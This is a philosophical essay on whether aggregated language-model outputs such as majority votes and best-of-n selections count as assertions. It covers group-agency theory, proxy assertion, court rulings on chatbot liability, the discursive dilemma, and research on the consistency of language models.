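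A fixed vote-counting program seems closer to the sunflower than to the robot, because it has no obvious goal. When it handles the question about 1001, its tally of the samples' answers could generously be called a representation, and displaying the winning answer an action. But it returns the most common string whatever happens. If all five samples misread the question, it wouldn't draw more samples or ask the user for clarification. The model may have beliefs and goals of its own, but they don't influence the count.

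A system that writes software might sample several fixes for a bug, vote on them, apply the winner and run the tests. If the tests fail, it records the failure and samples new fixes. The vote's result guides later steps, the goal stays the same while the means change, and the system acts on something outside itself. It therefore plausibly meets all three conditions, even though it contains the same vote-counting program. Revising a belief in response to evidence, using an answer to get something done and keeping a commitment all require a system that keeps operating after it has answered.

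Pettit allows that a group agent may be too short-lived to update its attitudes, as long as it would have updated them in other circumstances. The vote counter fails this condition because it would do the same thing however long it ran. It also isn't a problem that new samples replace old ones, since group agents persist through changes of personnel.

The samples' lack of consent also matters little here, because they are presumably more like bees in a hive than like people in a group. Pettit thinks human group agents need the intentional, if sometimes unwilling, acquiescence of their members. He contrasts them with ant colonies and beehives, which act like single agents although the insects never agreed to anything. He thinks people can't form a group in this way because they regard whatever they do for a group as their own action, for which others can hold them responsible.

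He also distinguishes a ready-made voice from one that a group constructs. A plain majority vote is ready-made, because an algorithm derives it directly from the members' views. A group constructs a voice when it checks the result of a vote against its earlier views and decides what to change. It will sometimes have to do this, because majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another. By this standard, a system has more of a mind of its own if a synthesiser notices and resolves conflicts than if it only counts votes.

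Voting also fits awkwardly with Pettit's distinction between reporting an attitude and avowing it. Someone who only reports a belief can later explain that they were mistaken about their own mind. A group agent can't, because it comes to hold a view when its authorised voice states it. If the five samples on 1001 are a poll of what the model tends to answer, an unlucky draw can misrepresent the model, and "no" is at best a report. If the system's view is whatever the vote returns, "no" can't misrepresent it, but the system may change its view every time someone asks.

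In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) doubts that even human groups are real agents. He argues that the members stay in control because they can vote strategically and influence which questions the group considers. Independent samples can't do either, so in this respect they control the outcome less than committee members do. But the developer can choose the questions, the number of samples and the rule for combining them. Moen also relies on the principle that one should attribute no more mind to a thing than its behaviour requires. This is a good argument against attributing a mind to a system that uses plain voting, because the five answers and the counting rule completely explain why the user received "no".

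### Preferences that appear only in groups

Such explanations get harder when the runs influence one another. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of language-model agents playing a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. At each step, two agents each choose one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent bases its choice on a record of its last five encounters, including its partners' choices. A group has reached consensus when at least 98% of its recent encounters produced a match.

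They used four models (QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) and eleven pairs of words, and all the agents in a group used the same model. Running the model for every choice would have been too slow in large groups, so they extracted its probabilities of choosing each word given each of the 1,365 possible memories, and drew the agents' choices from those. In checks, the simulations closely matched groups in which the models generated the words directly.

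Groups often ended up with preferences quite different from those of a single agent making its first choice. Some groups strengthened the single agents' preference, a few reversed it, and others developed a preference where the single agents had none. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". When choosing between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT or Llama agents on "his", although the single agents had nearly identical tendencies.

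The number of agents made a large difference. GPT-4o agents started with no preference between "White" and "African", and their groups settled on "African" this often:

| Agents in the group | Share settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Independent samples couldn't produce this result by voting. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, each answer is equally likely to win a vote among any odd number of its samples. If the model leans towards one answer, the vote leans further the same way. Voting can strengthen a preference, but it can't create or reverse one. The experiments by Flint and colleagues are relevant to systems whose runs exchange messages, such as OpenAI's multi-agent feature, but they give no reason to think that a plain vote has a disposition of its own.

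For systems whose runs do interact, the results show that nobody can predict the group's behaviour from its members' first answers. This is weaker than showing that the group has a mind. The "individual preference" in these experiments is only the choice an agent makes with an empty memory. Each agent also tends to respond in a certain way to any other memory it might have, and the simulations used only those tendencies and the rules of the game, so Moen could still explain the outcome at the level of the individual agents. The agents also earned points for matching, not for being right, so a group that always settles on "African" has settled on a convention and hasn't claimed that anything is true.

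### Speech without a central author

Perhaps the composite system seems a strange speaker because nothing inside it settles on a message and then delivers it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that nothing inside a person does this either. On his "multiple drafts" model, many processes in the brain work in parallel, and there is no central place where the results come together for an inner observer. According to *Book Review*, an online review of the book, this means that no "Central Meaner" controls what a person will say before it reaches the brain's speech centre.

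Dennett proposes that candidate words and thoughts compete, with at most a "virtual captain" that has no dictatorial power. Speech is a difficult case for him, as Real Sciences' *Dilemma of speech production* points out, because only one report comes out, which makes it easy to suppose that something inside must have decided on it. But a speaker may partly discover what they meant to say by saying it. The comparison with aggregated answers doesn't require all of Dennett's theory of consciousness. Sedivy criticises his attempt to explain consciousness in purely material terms, but seems to think his model of brain processes could be used without that aim.

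Suppose someone asks a woman whether 1001 is prime. It looks prime to her, so she is inclined to say "yes". She also half remembers that 7 goes into it, and she has a confused idea about adding up the digits. The inclination to say "no" is stronger, so she says "no". She has clearly asserted that 1001 is not prime, even if no single process in her brain produced the answer. If people speak this way, the fact that no single part of a composite system produced its answer is no reason to deny that the system asserts it.

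The argument removes an objection but gives little positive reason to treat the system as a speaker. Many things, including markets and the weather, produce one result from competing processes without asserting anything. The comparison also fits some designs better than others. Dennett's drafts affect one another while they are still forming, so they are more like branches that exchange information than like five finished texts put to a vote.

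The most important difference between the woman and the system is what happens after they answer. She remembers what she said, and it fits with her other beliefs. If she needs a prime number for a puzzle a minute later, she won't pick 1001, and if a friend insists that it is prime, she will be surprised and may argue. After the vote, the five samples have ended, the model's weights are unchanged, and the counter is ready for the next question. A user who asks again in a new conversation whether 1001 is prime may get the answer "yes".

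A defender of the composite system can point out that a speaker needs little memory. A man with severe amnesia who answers "no" and forgets the conversation a minute later has still made an assertion. This fits Pettit's view that an agent must be able to update its attitudes but may not last long enough to do so. Many systems also have a substitute for memory, because the answer stays in the conversation and later runs take it as input. If the conversation still contains the system's answer that 1001 isn't prime, the system will probably avoid 1001 when asked for a prime number near 1000.

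The reply is a good one for systems that feed their answers back in. Like the man with amnesia, they would have used their answer if someone had asked a further question straight away. The reply fails for a script that takes a vote, prints "no" and stops, since no part of the script would ever use the answer. But even in a system that reuses its answers, a further run of the model usually reads the earlier text and decides what to do with it. Someone who thinks the last run is the speaker will see the system's memory as something that run consults, as a person consults a diary.

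## The view that the provider is the speaker, or that nobody is

The provider has much more to lose than any part of the system if the answer about 1001 is wrong, because users can leave and courts can fine it. It therefore meets the requirement that an asserter be open to sanction far better than a model or a vote counter does. The provider also usually chooses how many samples to draw and how to combine them, and it presents the result to the user. Perhaps the system is only the provider's means of speaking, as a notice on a shop door is the shopkeeper's.

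Philosophers call this proxy assertion. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr quotes several who accept some version of it. Philip Nickel thinks it is absurd to hold a computer accountable for an assertion, and that responsibility lies with people, companies or nobody. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel hold that text-generating systems perform speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them.

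The idea extends easily to systems that combine samples, and in some ways it works better there. The five samples on 1001 become drafts, and the provider asserts only the answer it sends. The vote is also less puzzling because the provider, unlike the model, chose the rule of going by the most frequent answer, much as the forgetful man did with his friends.

The main weakness of treating the provider as the speaker is that usually nobody there has considered the claim. A shopkeeper decides when the shop opens before printing the notice, but the answer about 1001 doesn't exist until a user asks, and no employee reads it. Lackey's tobacco company at least had a spokesperson who chose what to say about disease X. Her committee with the automated report is a closer match, and in her view the committee didn't assert the report's conclusion.

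The provider might instead endorse in advance whatever the system returns, as someone who signs a blank cheque agrees to pay a sum they haven't chosen. This describes commitment fairly well, but it is an odd account of assertion. Suppose a model asked whether 1001 is prime answers "no" 60% of the time and "yes" 40% of the time, and the system returns the majority answer from five samples. The provider would then tell about one user in three that 1001 is prime and the rest that it isn't, without having any view on the question.

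### Whether the provider can answer for the claim

A responsibility gap arises when people would normally hold someone responsible for an event but nobody is a suitable candidate. Löhr takes one example from Matthias in which a lift that learns from a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and the lift was working as advertised.

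Löhr argues that speech creates its own kind of gap, because an assertion makes the speaker answerable to a particular person. Someone who tells a friend that the bank opens on Sundays is answerable to that friend, not to the whole community, for the truth of the claim. Löhr imagines a home assistant, Alexa 2.0, that keeps learning from its owner. If the owner orders chocolate through it and socks arrive, Amazon owes the owner an apology, so the proxy view works in this case. If the assistant says the sun is shining when it isn't, Löhr thinks it would be wrong to blame Amazon, which sold a product that has to make mistakes to learn. If the mistakes went on for months, Amazon would be liable for a defective product, but not for a false claim about the weather.

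We must then either broaden the notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots, or accept that they don't speak and that we have no language for what they do. Löhr prefers the first option. The second may be less drastic than it sounds, since people say that a clock "says" half past three without thinking that it asserts anything.

Löhr's case against the proxy view relies heavily on the assistant continuing to learn after it is sold. Most systems that combine samples don't learn from each user, and the provider can change the vote or the selector at any time. The provider can't predict an individual result, but it can estimate how often results will be wrong, and it effectively chooses an error rate when it draws five samples instead of 101. This makes it harder for the provider to claim it had no control. But being responsible for an error rate isn't the same as being responsible for the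 claim that 1001 is prime, so Löhr's distinction between a bad product and a false assertion still holds.

### What courts have decided

Courts have more readily attributed a chatbot's words to the company behind it. ACS's *Businesses liable for AI chatbot mistakes* describes a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a discount after booking. The airline's policy required him to apply beforehand. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was "responsible for its own actions", but a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the advice.

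Two German judgments from May 2026 give fuller reasons. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company whose two managing directors are doctors. According to the judgment, published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the company's chatbot gave the doctors three different specialist titles in reply to three questions. The doctors held none of these titles, two of which don't exist. Aesthetify argued that no human had decided on these answers and that the texts it had given the chatbot contained no such claims. The court replied that humans had decided to use the chatbot, even if they hadn't decided on each answer, and that it was merely a technical means of communicating with customers. The court allowed a further appeal. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees the case as a sign that judges will hold chatbot statements to the same standards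 as static content, which fits the comparison with a notice on a door.

The Hamm court's evidence that Aesthetify controlled its chatbot also counts against Löhr. After the complaint, Aesthetify stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a filter for the German word for a medical specialist. A company that can do this has considerable power over its chatbot's answers, although preventing future answers doesn't show that the company meant the earlier ones.

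The other judgment, LG München I (2026), came from a regional court in Munich and is closer to aggregation because the system had combined several sources into one text. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results, had linked a publishing house to subscription scams. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, not making assertions of its own, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own content. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court reasoned that the summaries were worded differently from their sources, that they contained claims found in no source, and that victims would otherwise have no legal remedy. The ruling was not yet final in June, according to The Star's *Court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case* (2026). A provider that combines its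 own model's samples would find Google's defence even harder to use, because the samples aren't somebody else's words.

However, being legally responsible for words is different from asserting them. The Munich order forbids Google to assert "and/or" spread the claims, so Google could breach it just by spreading them. Another law firm, SKW Schwarz, says the provider in such cases is liable "as if it had authored the content itself". A dog's owner can likewise be liable when the dog bites someone. The victims' need for a remedy is a good reason to hold Google liable, but it isn't evidence of who was speaking. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, also welcome the ruling for the accountability it brings.

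How much the rulings matter depends on the account of assertion. For Peirce, an asserter takes on liability to penalties, so the rulings are fairly good evidence that providers assert. On Grice's account the rulings are nearly irrelevant, because nobody at Google intended readers to believe that this publisher ran scams. Nobody would have a legal case over most false answers, including "yes" on 1001, but those answers could still be assertions.

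### Arguments that nobody asserts the answer

If neither the provider nor any part of the system asserts the answer, perhaps nobody does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go furthest by denying that the words mean anything. "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and they argue that only the speaker's intention settles which. In their view, a model has no such intention, because it encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers either way and learns only which tokens tend to follow which. But the encoding is the same only at the network's first step. Later steps combine each token's numbers with those of the tokens around it, so "bat" is represented differently in different sentences.

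They also appeal to sampling. A woman giving directions can choose among many phrasings that all make the same claim, whereas a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question, as in the five samples on 1001. A large vote hides the inconsistency by returning the same answer nearly every time, but counting strings can't give them a meaning they lacked, so aggregation leaves the main argument unchanged. Selection doesn't change it either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of a book has meaning, because the author's original did. But if an ant happened to leave a trail in the shape of a sentence, a photograph of the trail would mean no more than the trail did. A selector that returns sample 2 word for word is also copying, so its output has only whatever meaning the sample had.

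In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen accepts that an LLM's words have their conventional meaning but argues that the LLM can't assert anything with them. Asserting, as on Grice's account, requires intentions about the hearer's mind. It therefore requires a theory of mind, which Tiehen understands as a grasp of how mental states cause behaviour. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Tiehen argues that no system can learn about causes from statistical patterns alone. For example, in old records from Murcia in Spain, rain was 71% more likely if the local church had prayed for it in the previous month. We can't tell from the correlation alone whether prayer brings rain or whether droughts lead both to prayer and, eventually, to rain.

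One difficulty for Tiehen's argument is that GPT-4 scored 93%, and human adults 82%, on questions about what one person thinks another person thinks, and so on through six levels. Tiehen replies that a model can do well by learning how words such as "belief" and "desire" pattern together. The causal premise also looks weaker for models that learn partly by acting and seeing what happens, since Pearl thinks one tells causes from correlations by intervening. Tiehen also concedes that the argument may not apply if asserting only requires expressing a belief.

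Voting gives Tiehen's conclusion further support that doesn't depend on Pearl. Even if each sample intended the user to believe its own answer, no sample intends the user to believe the result of the count, and the program that counts the answers has no intentions. If a selector or synthesiser produces the final answer instead, the argument is about as strong as it is for a single run.

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that chatbots can't cooperate in the way that assertion requires. Partners in a cooperative conversation respect each other, meaning that each is disposed to take the other's aims in the conversation into account, and this respect demands respect in return. But we owe someone an apology if we walk away while they are mid-sentence, and we don't owe a chatbot one if we close the tab while it is answering. Since we owe chatbots no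 respect, Almotahari concludes that they have none for us.

The inference is doubtful, because a system might reliably attend to what a user wants to learn without being something that rudeness can harm. Almotahari suggests that chatbots can't be harmed in this way, so the dispute is again about whether an asserter must have interests. Aggregation doesn't affect this main argument, because running a model five times doesn't make it more vulnerable to harm. But it does weaken Almotahari's supporting argument that models are at best indifferent to truth, since developers train them to produce plausible text. Many verifiers and synthesisers are trained on whether answers are correct, so at least part of the system aims at getting things right.

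Mallory (2023) holds in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that the outputs are literally meaningless, but that people who converse with chatbots needn't be confused. They are using the text as a prop in a game of make-believe, as an actor might use a banana as Brutus's dagger. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA, thought its users were deluded after his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Mallory compares her to a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

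Aggregation makes fictionalism slightly stronger, because discarded samples aren't a character's words, just as a novelist's deleted drafts aren't. Mallory points out that Siri has remained the same character while its software has changed. The character could presumably also survive a change from one sample to a vote. It is less clear that users are pretending, since someone who asks about 1001 to finish their homework seems to believe the answer.

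### Answers as instrument readings

Mallory replies that make-believe can be a way of learning about the world. Saying that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot involves imagining Italy as a boot, but it tells the listener where a real town is. People similarly treat the marks on a calculator's screen as answers, and they gain knowledge from them although the calculator asserts nothing. Almotahari suggests that language models may be like reliable clocks, which are indicators rather than informants because people learn the time by observing them, not by relying on testimony.

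The view that nobody is the speaker fits aggregated answers rather well. A scientist with five unreliable thermometers might go by the most common reading, and nobody would ask which thermometer asserted it. A user can learn from a vote that 1001 isn't prime if the system is reliable on such questions and the user has good reason to think so. If a synthesiser supplies the factorisation 7 × 11 × 13, the user can check it by multiplying, whether or not anybody asserted it.

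Treating the answer as an instrument reading has drawbacks, however. A thermometer measures one quantity, so its past accuracy is a good guide to its next reading, but a system that is excellent at arithmetic may be poor at law. The user therefore needs evidence of reliability for each kind of question. With a reading, that evidence is all the user has, whereas a hearer can also rely on a cooperative speaker to try to get things right for them. Almotahari notes that discovering the speaker didn't care would undermine the hearer's justification for believing the claim, unless there was independent evidence of reliability.

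The user would also have nobody to hold to the claim. The provider could still be liable for a faulty product, as the maker of a bad thermometer might be, but it wouldn't have vouched for the answer. If the answer is only a reading, a user who tells a friend that 1001 isn't prime is the first to assert it and has to defend it alone.

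## Whether voted answers to linked questions are consistent

All of these views can explain why a user who asks about 1001 receives "no". Their implications start to differ when a user asks several questions whose answers depend on one another. A person's beliefs ought to be consistent, so if a composite system has beliefs of its own, its answers to such questions should be consistent too.

A legal example shows how voting can prevent this. A court should find a defendant liable for breach of contract if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Suppose three samples each answer all three questions about a case:

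| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Sample 2 | yes | no | no |
| Sample 3 | no | yes | no |
| Vote on each question | yes | yes | no |

Each sample's answers are consistent, but the voted answers given to the user are that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant isn't liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. They took the court case from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager.

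Drawing more samples makes inconsistency more likely. Suppose a model is equally likely to take each of the three positions above. If the system answers each question from one fresh run, the three answers are consistent about 52% of the time. If it instead takes a vote of 101 fresh runs on each question, the answers are inconsistent more than 99% of the time, because each vote almost always picks the model's most probable answer to that question, and those three answers are inconsistent.

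The inconsistency is no problem if a vote only reports what the model tends to answer, because the model does usually answer "yes" to the first two questions and "no" to the third. But if the three answers are assertions by a single speaker, such as the composite system or the provider, that speaker has contradicted itself. People have inconsistent beliefs too, so one contradiction doesn't prove that the system has no beliefs. But a person who noticed the conflict would probably change something, while a program that counts votes one question at a time can't detect it.

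### List and Pettit's theorem

Perhaps a better counting rule would solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule of a very broad kind can. They consider a group of at least two members who judge a list of propositions that includes P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q". Each member's judgments are complete (they accept either each proposition or its negation), consistent (they never accept both) and deductively closed (they accept everything on the list that follows from what they accept). The group's judgments should have the same three properties, and the rule should meet three conditions:

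- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every combination of judgments that such members could hold.
- **Anonymity.** If two members swapped all their judgments, the result would be the same.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem is that no rule meets all three conditions and always gives the group complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments.

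The contract case proves the result for three samples. Let P be the claim that there was a contract and Q the claim that the defendant broke it. Two samples accept P, two accept Q, and two accept the negation of "P and Q". Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the rule must accept all three claims or reject all three. It can't accept them all, because they can't all be true. If it rejects them all, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, a claim the rule has rejected.

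Self-consistency voting meets all three conditions because it accepts whatever answers the samples give, counts each sample once, and treats every question alike. With yes-or-no questions and an odd number of samples, its answers are also complete, so some sets of samples must produce voted answers that are inconsistent with one another. The theorem assumes that each sample is consistent, which a language model's samples may not be, but List and Pettit note that less consistent members would only make it harder to reach consistent group answers.

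A vote weighted by confidence, like DeepConf's, doesn't meet anonymity, since a sample with a high score counts for more. But List, in *Collective Wisdom*, describes a later theorem, proved with the economist Franz Dietrich, that doesn't require anonymity. If the questions are suitably connected, the only rules that meet its conditions always copy one particular member or always say the opposite. A weighted vote that gives each sample the same weight on every question can therefore still contradict itself, unless one sample outweighs all the others combined.

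### Ways out of the dilemma

Every way of avoiding the contradiction gives up something. Here is what several procedures return in the contract case:

| Procedure | Contract? | Broken? | Liable? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises and derive the conclusion | yes | yes | yes | systematicity |
| Vote only on the conclusion | no answer | no answer | no | systematicity and completeness |
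| Return sample 2 whole | yes | no | no | anonymity |
| Require more than two thirds of the votes | no answer | no answer | no answer | completeness |

The premise-based procedure, in the first row, finds the defendant liable although only one sample did. It can also return a conclusion that no sample reached. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. Each would agree only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss is bearable. Each rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each claim is accepted by two of the three, so the premise-based procedure approves the sacrifice.

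This is some of the best support for treating the composite system as a separate speaker, because the conclusion isn't the view of any sample. But somebody has to decide which questions are the premises. Someone who is more confident that the defendant isn't liable than that there was a breach could just as reasonably start with liability and conclude that there was no breach. Legal doctrine settles the order for a court, but a chatbot takes questions on any subject, and its developer can hardly list all the connections in advance.

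The conclusion-based procedure, in the second row, avoids the contradiction by leaving the premises undecided. Ordinary self-consistency voting does the same when the user asks only about liability, even though the two samples that answer "no" give conflicting reasons. The contradiction appears once the user also asks whether there was a contract and whether the defendant broke it.

If every sample is consistent, requiring more than two thirds of the votes for each answer keeps the answers to three linked questions consistent. Fewer than a third of the samples can reject any one answer, so at least one sample must accept all three, and that sample doesn't contradict itself. With 512 samples, an answer would need at least 342 votes. The threshold rises with the number of linked questions, to more than 90% for ten, so the system would often return no answer.

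The remaining option is to return one sample whole, as best-of-n does. List and Pettit compare this kind of procedure to giving one member the authority to decide for the group. In best-of-n, that member is the highest-scoring sample, and the response is consistent if that sample is.

However, this ensures consistency only within a single response. Suppose a user asks the three questions in separate conversations, and the system draws new samples each time. For the first question, the selector might pick a run that reasons like sample 2 and answers that there was a contract. For the second, it might pick one that reasons like sample 3 and answers that the defendant broke it. For the third, either kind of run would answer that the defendant isn't liable. The user again receives "yes", "yes" and "no", although every answer came from a run with a coherent view of the case.

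### Which procedure is most reliable

Consistency can't settle which procedure to use, since the premise-based procedure and sample 2 are both consistent but disagree about whether the defendant broke the contract. List compares how often different procedures find the truth. Suppose there was a contract and the defendant did break it, and each sample has a 65% chance of being right about each of these facts, independently of the other. A sample then finds the defendant liable only 42% of the time (0.65 × 0.65), so a vote on liability will usually be wrong:

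| Number of samples | Vote on liability is right | Votes on both premises are right |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | 88% |
| 101 | 6% | over 99% |

Voting on the conclusion does much better when the defendant isn't liable, because its mistakes are mostly false acquittals. With the premise-based procedure, the chance of a correct verdict approaches certainty in both cases.

By the same arithmetic, the dilemma can arise without an unusual set of samples. If a model answers "yes" to each of two independent premises with a probability between 50% and about 71% (the square root of one half), it will accept both in the same sample less than half the time. A majority vote over many samples will then return "yes" to each premise but "no" to whether both are true.

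List's result depends on the members being independent and usually right about each premise. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports that samples from one model are far from independent in the relevant sense. They tend to be right together on some questions and wrong together on others, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.97. For N samples with correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent votes is

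$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Even at 0.53, 101 samples are worth only about two independent votes. A large vote on a premise that the model usually gets wrong will also be wrong, so voting on premises helps only where the model usually judges them correctly.

In *Collective Intelligence through Aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) extend the theory to questions with many possible answers, such as economic forecasts. They ask whether a procedure can be consistent, find the truth and resist strategic voting, and conclude that the median, "though imperfect, performs reasonably well". LMU's article on the study, *How groups make good decisions* (2026), reports that these three aims often conflict when questions are connected. It also explains that outliers affect the median less than they affect some other methods, and that the median becomes more accurate as the group grows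 if the members are competent and independent.

The median doesn't guarantee consistency, though. Suppose three samples estimate a firm's income, costs and profit as 100, 90 and 10; 80, 20 and 60; and 50, 40 and 10. The medians are 80, 40 and 10, but an income of 80 and costs of 40 would leave a profit of 40. For yes-or-no questions, the median of an odd number of answers is the majority answer, so the result in the contract case is the same as before.

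Independent samples can't vote strategically, but a developer can influence the outcome by choosing which questions count as premises. One of Dietrich and List's suggestions is the premise-based approach of aggregating answers to the key questions first and inferring the other answers from them. They also consider restricting the inputs to combinations of judgments that produce consistent results, but an ordinary vote can't exclude samples because of how they disagree.

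### Measurements of consistency

The theorems prove that contradictions are possible but don't show that they are common. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) tested models on 390 case files, each with several linked questions about matters such as schedules, access rules and diagnoses. For each question, the model had to decide whether a statement followed from the file, contradicted it or was left open. For five models, the researchers included self-consistency voting among the methods, and they warn that it can return answers that contradict each other because it takes a separate vote on each question.

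Their own system translates each answer into logic and uses a solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true. When the solver finds a conflict, the model receives the clashing answers and revises one of them. This raised the share of case files with consistent answers from 56% to 94%. The share of "unknown" answers hardly changed, so the improvement didn't come from the model committing to fewer answers. The results don't show how many of the original contradictions resembled the discursive dilemma, because a model can also contradict itself without any voting.

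Salla and colleagues also describe a vote that ignores any answer inconsistent with the answers already given. In the contract case, this would make the verdict depend on the order of the questions. If the user asks about the contract, then the breach, then liability, the first two votes return "yes" and the system has to ignore every "no" on liability, so it answers that the defendant is liable. If the user asks about liability first, the system answers "no", then accepts that there was a contract and has to deny that the defendant broke it. A human group that feels bound by its earlier decisions has the same problem. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, and must then make its September decision about other spending consistent with both promises.

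Older systems used similar repairs. According to *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), BeliefBank stores a model's answers and uses a solver to flip those that conflict with the rest, while ConCoRD generates several candidate answers to each question and chooses among them partly by how consistent they are with each other. There is more reason to attribute coherent beliefs to these systems than to a plain vote. But those beliefs would belong to the whole system, because the model's own answers may be as inconsistent as before.

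Answers to linked questions can be quite inconsistent. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked 12 models to compare pairs of items, for example by date, and checked whether all of each model's comparisons fitted one order. No model was fully consistent. On one set of 20 items, 9.5% of DeepSeek-R1's comparisons and 14.7% of o4-mini's contradicted the order the researchers built from that model's answers. These were ordinary answers without voting, so voting did not cause the inconsistency.

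Voting might even reduce this kind of inconsistency. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and combined the answers. For the largest models, the chance of a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, was below 1%. They modelled the preferences by giving each outcome an average value μ and a random variation σ:

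$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which exceeds one half exactly when its argument is positive. If the formula is right, the majority prefers x to y only when x has the higher average value, so a vote over many samples can't produce a cycle. The samples then disagree only because they vary randomly around a single ranking, and voting removes that variation.

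But these were preferences, not factual claims, and the result doesn't carry over to every kind of question. In the contract case, random variation around a single view is enough to produce the contradiction, as happens with the model that is right about each premise 65% of the time. Voting can therefore make a system's rankings more coherent while making its verdicts less coherent.

### A model as an aggregate of its authors

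Some of a model's contradictions may come from a kind of vote during training. A language model learns to predict text written by many people, so its confidence in a sentence might reflect how many of them present it as true. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, tested this idea in an early experiment with simulated authors. Suppose one author ranks three tennis players by height as A, B, C, a second as B, C, A and a third as C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but the majority beliefs are not, because two thirds of the authors believe that A is taller than B, two thirds that B is taller than C, and two thirds that C is taller than A.

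Betz and Richardson created 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some of 200 items, which can be thought of as tennis players, and wrote truthful texts in a tiny artificial language that could express only "taller" and "shorter". The texts often included short arguments, such as that 2 is taller than 1, 1 is taller than 9, so 2 is taller than 9. Each society produced 101,000 texts. The researchers then trained a separate model on each society's texts, using the T5 design with random initial weights.

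The researchers measured a model's belief that player 2 was taller than player 3 by hiding the word between the two names and reading off the probability the model gave to "taller". They compared this probability with the society's vote ratio, the average score over all authors. Each author scored 1 for believing the sentence, 0 for believing the opposite and 0.5 for having no view they could express. The probability was close to the vote ratio when most authors had a view, and further from it when many had none.

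The models also picked up the societies' contradictions. Betz and Richardson took sets of three sentences that couldn't all be true and counted a violation whenever the two lowest degrees of belief added up to more than 1. Some models violated as many as one in five of these constraints. Models tended to be more inconsistent when their society's vote ratios were more inconsistent, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson attribute the models' inconsistency to aggregation, for lack of another explanation. The evidence for this is fairly good but not conclusive, since the correlation accounts for only about 29% of the variation between models.

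The researchers then trained each model on its own writing. At each of 600 steps, the model continued sentences to which it assigned a high probability. The researchers kept well-formed sentences from the highest-scoring texts and trained the model to fill in the missing "taller" or "shorter" in each. In one group of societies, with 15 authors who disagreed a lot, violations fell from about 15% to under 4%. Further training on the authors' texts brought no comparable improvement. The models sometimes wrote sentences to which they assigned a low probability, apparently because these followed from others with a high probability, and training on them changed the models' probabilities. The probabilities gradually stabilized, and the models didn't become consistent just by becoming less confident about everything.

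The experiment had no true ranking, so it can't show whether the more consistent beliefs were more accurate. Betz and Richardson also leave open whether models trained on ordinary language become inconsistent for the same reason, or could improve in the same way.

If a model's confidence in a claim reflects the share of authors in its training data who hold it, the view that the model is the speaker loses some of its appeal. That view seemed to offer one source behind many conflicting samples, but the model would itself be something like a tally of those authors' opinions, and a vote among its samples would be a second tally on top of the first. The three authors' rankings would make the model about 67% confident in each of three claims that can't all be true, and large votes on separate questions would return all three.

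Inconsistent answers don't by themselves show that a model has no beliefs. A person who learned the players' heights from several newspapers might have equally inconsistent beliefs, and they would still be that person's own. The person could also notice the conflict while answering and correct it. The models in the experiment did something similar without an outside solver, but only because training kept changing their weights. A model with fixed weights can detect a conflict only within a run, and when separate questions are put to a vote, no single run contains all the answers.

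## What agreement among samples shows about belief

Votes taken one question at a time can look decisive even if the answers to different questions are inconsistent with each other. If a system asks a model 100 times whether 1001 is prime and 80 of the answers are "no", the model isn't necessarily 80% sure that 1001 isn't prime.

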